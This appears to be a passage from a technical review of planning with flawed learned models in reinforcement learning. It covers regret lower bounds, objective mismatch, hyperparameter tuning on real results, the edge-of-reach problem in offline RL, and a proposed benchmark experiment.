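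PlanU normally ranks actions by their average return plus the bonus, so it does not avoid risky actions as a pessimistic planner would. It also takes the next states and rewards from the environment during the search. This avoids the errors of a learned verifier, but it requires an environment where the planner can try actions before committing to them.

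## Why is performance under severe model error still unclear?

Unlike PlanU, most planners must act before they see any real result. For them, part of the uncertainty about severe model error is unavoidable, because the model does not contain the information needed to resolve it. The rest comes from how researchers have run their experiments.

### Two worlds, one model

The delivery robot, which has never driven through the basement, could have the same driving history in two different hospitals. The basement route takes 20 minutes in one, where the fire door is shut, and 7 in the other, where someone has propped it open. The corridor takes 10 minutes in both. The robot learns the same map in either hospital and gets the same result from every model evaluation, so it must choose between the routes in the same way.

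If the planner takes the basement route with probability q, its average regret is 10q minutes when the door is shut and 3(1 − q) minutes when it is open. The worst case is smallest at q = 3/13, where both are about 2.3 minutes. No planner that uses only the map can guarantee a lower average regret, however large its evaluation budget. In general, if the wrong choice has regret a in one world and b in the other, the lowest average regret a planner can guarantee is ab/(a + b).

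This argument also applies to ensembles, penalties and ambiguity sets if the robot computes them from the same drives, because then they can only change q. A pessimistic robot takes the corridor, which is the better choice on average if the door is shut in more than 23% of such hospitals. But the robot can't learn from its map how often the door is shut in such hospitals. The result of a test of pessimism therefore depends heavily on which surprises the researchers include. If every surprise is a shut door, a pessimistic robot will appear skilled merely because it is cautious.

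*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman et al., 2025) gives an example with two slot machines. The training data cover only machine A, which pays out half the time. The models in the ensemble disagreed about ten times as much about machine B as about A. With a large enough penalty for disagreement, the agent always played A, even when B was better. Without the penalty, it tried B briefly and then kept to the better machine. It earned slightly less than the penalized agent when B was worse and clearly more when B was better. However, the agent had 100 plays to learn which machine was better, whereas a robot delivering one parcel makes only one trip.

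### What a slightly wrong approximation can cost

The two-worlds argument concerns plans the model gives no information about. Other results show that planning can be hard even when an approximation is close to the truth for every plan.

Suppose each plan has d numerical features, such as its length and the number of doors on the way, and some weighted sum of them is always within ε of the plan's true value. The planner knows the features but not the weights, and each query gives it the exact true value of one plan. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, ask how many queries it needs to find a plan within δ of the best. Their lower bound comes from a needle in a haystack:

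1. A space with many dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are nearly at right angles to each other. Give each plan one of these directions as its features, scaled to length 1, so that the product of any two plans' features is at most ε in size.
2. Let one plan be worth 1 and all the others 0. If the weights equal the winning plan's own features, the weighted sum is 1 for the winner and within ε of 0 for every other plan. The approximation is therefore accurate to within ε, whichever plan wins.
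3. A query about a losing plan returns 0, which rules out only that plan. On average, the planner must query about half of them.

With ε = 0.3 and 1,000 features, there can be about 77,000 plans, so finding the best one takes about 38,000 queries on average. Sixteen queries would find it about 0.02% of the time.

In general, some sets of features require at least

½ · exp[ (d − 1)/8 · (ε/δ)² ]

queries. With 1,000 features, a guarantee of 2ε can need 18 trillion queries and a guarantee of 5ε can need 74. At ε√d, or about 32ε, the bound no longer rules anything out.

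Near that level, a planner can succeed with few queries. It queries the values of at most 4d log log d + 16 plans with well-spread features, fits feature weights to those values by least squares, and chooses the plan whose features have the highest weighted sum. This plan's value is at most 2ε(1 + √(2d)) below the best. With d = 8 features and ε = 0.01, about 39 queries are enough to come within 0.1 of the best value.

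Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, had already proved a similar lower bound for problems with H successive decisions. If linear functions approximate the values only to within an error of order √(H/d), the number of trials an agent needs can grow exponentially with H. This holds even if the environment is deterministic and only the rewards are unknown. A similar bound applies when linear functions approximate the model instead of the values.

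These are worst cases. Lattimore and colleagues point out that some features make the problem easy, but Du and colleagues argue that a hard problem of the kind they construct exists for almost any set of features. Neither result shows how often real planning problems are this hard.

The bounds also assume that queries return true values, so the only error comes from the approximation. A planner with a flawed model gets wrong answers to its queries. The least-squares method still has a guarantee if every answer is within β of the true value, even if the errors are systematic, but the bound on the loss grows to 2[ε + (ε + β)√(2d)]. In the example with 8 features, β = 0.05 raises the possible loss from 0.1 to 0.5. An error as large as the robot's 13 minutes for the basement would make the guarantee useless.

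Lattimore and colleagues contrast planning with ordinary prediction, where the approximation adds only about ε² to the average squared error, regardless of the number of features. A planner does worse because it chooses the plan itself.

### Severity has no common scale

Researchers need a measure of severity to say how well a correction withstands severe model error, and prediction error is a poor one. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) trained 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 of the half-cheetah. They compared the reward each model earned in planning with its likelihood, a measure of how much probability it gave to what really happened. Higher likelihood went somewhat with higher reward on recordings of expert behaviour, but there was no clear relationship on data covering the whole range of states.

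Lambert and colleagues then deliberately damaged one cart model. They adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, and cut its reward from 176 to 98 while its likelihood slightly improved. The planned actions looked much the same except at one moment, when a small change in the prediction altered the outcome. They call the general problem objective mismatch, because the model is trained to predict accurately but planning needs it to lead to good decisions. A later survey by Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reviews the many proposed solutions and describes the question of how best to train the model as unresolved.

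*Not All Errors Matter* (2026) finds the same mismatch with newer models. It tested 48 types of model in a task with a key and a door, adding controlled amounts of noise to relevant and irrelevant parts of the state. Models whose total errors agreed to within 1% had success rates that differed by up to 60 percentage points. A model with noise only on irrelevant variables succeeded 97% of the time. Measuring each variable's error separately didn't solve the problem either. One learned model had small errors on every variable but never predicted that the agent would pick up the key, so the agent never reached the goal.

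The right measure of model error can also change with the task. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a model on TwoRoom. For goals 25 steps away, success rose from 78% to 84% to 94% as one-step error fell. For more distant goals, the version with the lowest one-step error performed worst. The versions also differed in how many past observations they used, which may explain part of this result.

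In *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (2026), halving a model's predicted responses on Reacher increased its five-step error but improved planning. Removing the responses increased the error and reduced success in all nine settings, so accuracy still matters when the damage is large enough. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026), a change in the action data improved an offline error measure on three tasks, but none of the eight comparisons showed clearly whether it helped or hurt CEM's success.

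In Wang's obstacle arena, a three-member ensemble predicted more accurately than a single network without built-in physics, with a squared error of 0.90 against 1.47, but planning with the ensemble led to collisions in 38% of episodes, compared with 14% for the single network. Wang limits the conclusion to settings where the robot can't see everything and costs change abruptly, and says that more accurate prediction does go with better planning in smoother, fully visible tasks.

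Researchers can't use error size to compare a slip probability that is off by 0.3, a predictor rounded to 4 bits and a verifier with 10% of its verdicts flipped. They would have to measure how much each error lowers the planner's performance.

### Tuning can supply the missing information

Most corrections have a setting, such as a penalty weight, that determines how much to distrust the model. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much such settings matter for MOPO, which trains a policy inside a learned model and penalises uncertain steps. They tuned the type and weight of the penalty, the length of simulated runs and the size of the ensemble separately for each of 12 D4RL datasets. This raised the average score from 34.2 to 65.2 and the score on one walking dataset from about 0 to 80.

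The best settings varied widely between datasets, with penalty weights from 0.2 to 39 and simulated runs from 5 to 47 steps. A single configuration for all 12 datasets, which adjusted the penalty weight automatically during training, averaged 49.0. Roughly half of the improvement therefore required tuning for each dataset separately.

This is more of a concern because researchers in this field often tune their methods using real results. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) reports that many methods that supposedly learn from recordings alone chose their settings through extensive, undocumented trials in the real environment. Ni and colleagues say openly that they and the methods they compare against tune on performance in the true environment. *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) calls separate tuning for each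 dataset "overly optimistic" for practical use and instead uses one configuration for each family of tasks.

In the two-hospital example, trying several penalty weights on real trips would reveal whether the fire door is shut. Choosing the weight that worked best would give the planner this information, so the penalty would appear to supply knowledge that came from the trips. The same weight could be wrong in the next hospital.

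Jackson and colleagues propose counting the episodes used to choose a policy. They train policies with settings drawn from a range fixed for each method, then use a bandit algorithm to choose among eight of the policies, running one noisy episode at a time. They report the chosen policy's true score after each number of episodes, which distinguishes a method that needs 100 episodes from one that needs five.

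*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fellows, Wibault and colleagues, 2025) reports more optimistic results. Its method, TOReL, chooses settings using an ensemble's predicted returns and an estimate of how far the models are from the true dynamics, both computed from recorded data. TOReL matched or beat a bandit that tuned settings using real trials, which is good evidence that real trials are often unnecessary on standard benchmarks. But two hospitals with identical recordings would still get identical settings, even if they differed in ways the recordings don't show, so offline tuning can't remove the limit on the robot's guaranteed performance.

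### A gain with a different cause

Even when a correction is tuned fairly, it may work for a reason unrelated to model error. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned model with the exact simulator and leaving everything else unchanged. If model error were the only problem, performance should have improved. The table shows scores for MOBILE, a leading method that penalises uncertainty, and for RAVL, the paper's own method.

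| Robot and dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, exact simulator | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, exact simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
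| Walker, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

The exact simulator has no uncertainty, so every uncertainty penalty becomes zero. The collapse in performance on the hopper and walker therefore applies to all methods that use such penalties, though performance on the half-cheetah mostly did not collapse.

The cause is the short simulated runs that these methods use to limit model error. The agent can reach some states, which Sims and colleagues call edge-of-reach states, only on the last step of a run. It uses their estimated values to update the values of earlier states, but it never simulates an action from them, so it never corrects those estimates. Suppose such a state is worth 5, but the value network initially estimates 50, and γ = 0.9. Ignoring rewards, the state before it gets a value of 45 and the one before that about 40, so the agent learns to head for a state whose value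 it has never corrected.

In a simple two-dimensional task, correcting the values of states at the edge of reach fixed the failure completely, although these states made up only 0.4% of those the agent sampled. On D4RL, the estimated values exploded while the predicted rewards stayed below 10 and were no higher than the true ones, which also suggests that model error was not the cause. The usual penalties for model uncertainty helped because that uncertainty tends to be high at the edge of reach. RAVL instead takes the minimum over an ensemble of value functions, and works with either the learned model or the true one.

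Sims and colleagues note that learned models are already very accurate on these benchmarks, so the edge-of-reach problem dominates. Their result therefore doesn't rule out that penalties can correct model error, but it does make success on D4RL weak evidence about severe model error. This applies to the offline ensemble results described earlier, such as Chen and colleagues' comparison of their method with MOBILE. The edge-of-reach problem concerns training a value function, and doesn't arise in the same way for a planner like CEM that scores only the final predicted state.

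Ni and colleagues addressed the same problem with longer simulated runs, which give less weight to the estimated value of the last state. With γ = 0.99, its weight is 95% after 5 steps and 8% after 256. Their method, NEUBAY, uses 100 models and no penalty, and stops a run when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the training data. It averaged 80.1 on 12 locomotion datasets, against 83.6 for the best cautious method. Stopping runs at the 90th percentile of disagreement instead lowered the average to 22.5, because values were again badly overestimated.

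A small penalty barely changed NEUBAY's average score, and a large one lowered it to 57.4. But on one hopper dataset, a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. NEUBAY also did much worse than the best model-based competitor on mazes for a four-legged robot (28.8 against 64.9), where the data were narrow and contact with the walls was hard to predict. Penalties made its results there even worse.

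### What the main studies tested

The table compares the main experiments on planning with a flawed model. "Range" means how far the researchers varied the error.

| Study | Evaluations | Kind of error | Range | Compared with | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam and colleagues, Frozen Lake | 4,000 simulations | Wrong slip probability | Off by 0 to 0.5 | Tree search without a worst case | Radius fixed at 0.5 |
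| Talvitie and colleagues, Go-Right | Up to 40 simulated runs | Information missing from the model | 2 or 10 prize lights | Q-learning | In the real environment |
| Wang, obstacle arena | 50 plans | Limited data and view | One model in the penalty test | No penalty | All tested weights reported |
| Zhang and colleagues, four tasks | CEM, four predictions per plan | Limited data | With or without one corner of a room | No penalty | All tested weights reported |
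| Jia and colleagues, Push-T | 9,000 plans | Rounded predictor | Full precision to 3 bits | Average of demonstrations | Rule fixed on practice tasks |
| Oren and colleagues, Go and chess | 8 to 256 simulations | Value-network error, exact rules | Not varied | Gumbel AlphaZero | On Go with 64 simulations |
| Hou, maths answers | 32 answers | Randomly flipped verdicts | 0% to 50% | Majority vote | No correction tested |

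The studies that covered the widest range of model error mostly used thousands of evaluations or tested no correction. The Go-Right study comes closest to combining a small budget, severe systematic error and a correction, but its agents learned over many real episodes and were tuned on real performance. Jia and colleagues had DINO-WM choose among as few as five plans on Metaworld, where its predictions were poor, but they didn't use an ensemble or a penalty. CMAX was compared with Q-learning on a grid with up to 80% ice, but it could learn from thousands of real steps.

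### An experiment that would fill the gap

Researchers could combine these elements in one study, using simulators that can return to the same starting state. They could calculate regret exactly on a small grid. Tests on Push-T and Acrobot would show whether the results carry over to learned models.

Each planner would get 4, 16, 64 or 1,024 evaluations per decision. Each simulated run with one ensemble member would count as one evaluation.

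The study would include four kinds of model error: sampling noise, a region missing from the training data, a variable that the model can't represent, and a change in the environment after training. Each missing region would come in two versions with identical training data, one containing a shortcut and the other a trap, so that a planner couldn't do well just by being cautious about everything.

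**Severity.** The scale would be the harm done to an uncorrected planner with 1,024 evaluations:

severity = (value with an exact model − value with the flawed model) / (value with an exact model − value of the fallback).

The fallback is a policy trained on the same data without a model. At a severity of 0 the error is harmless, at 1 the planner does no better than the fallback, and above 1 it does worse. On Push-T, rounding the predictor to 4 bits has a severity of 2.4 for DINO-WM but only 0.6 for JEPA-WM, with full precision standing in for an exact model and the average of demonstrations as the fallback. The study would tune each kind of error to severities of about 0.5, 1 and 2, and also test an undamaged model. If an error can't be made that severe, as may happen with sampling noise, the researchers would report the highest severity they reached.

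A comparison of methods would include an uncorrected planner, an ensemble average, a penalty for disagreement, worst-case planning, Bayesian shrinkage, a shorter horizon, and a selective planner that switches to the fallback when uncertainty is high. Two controls would help identify the cause of any gain. Running every method with the exact simulator would reveal any benefits unrelated to model error. Comparing the selective planner with one that switches equally often, but at random, would show whether the uncertainty estimate helps beyond making the planner more cautious.

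The researchers would tune all settings on separate practice tasks with an error severity of at most 0.5, then freeze them before testing more severe errors. Following Jackson and colleagues, they would do this once with 8 real episodes for tuning and once with 64, and report the results separately.

The main result would be the severity of model error at which each method starts to perform worse than the fallback, for each budget and kind of error. An experiment needs about 1,600 independent episodes per method and setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points between success rates near 50%, at the 5% significance level. Starting every method from the same states could reduce that number.
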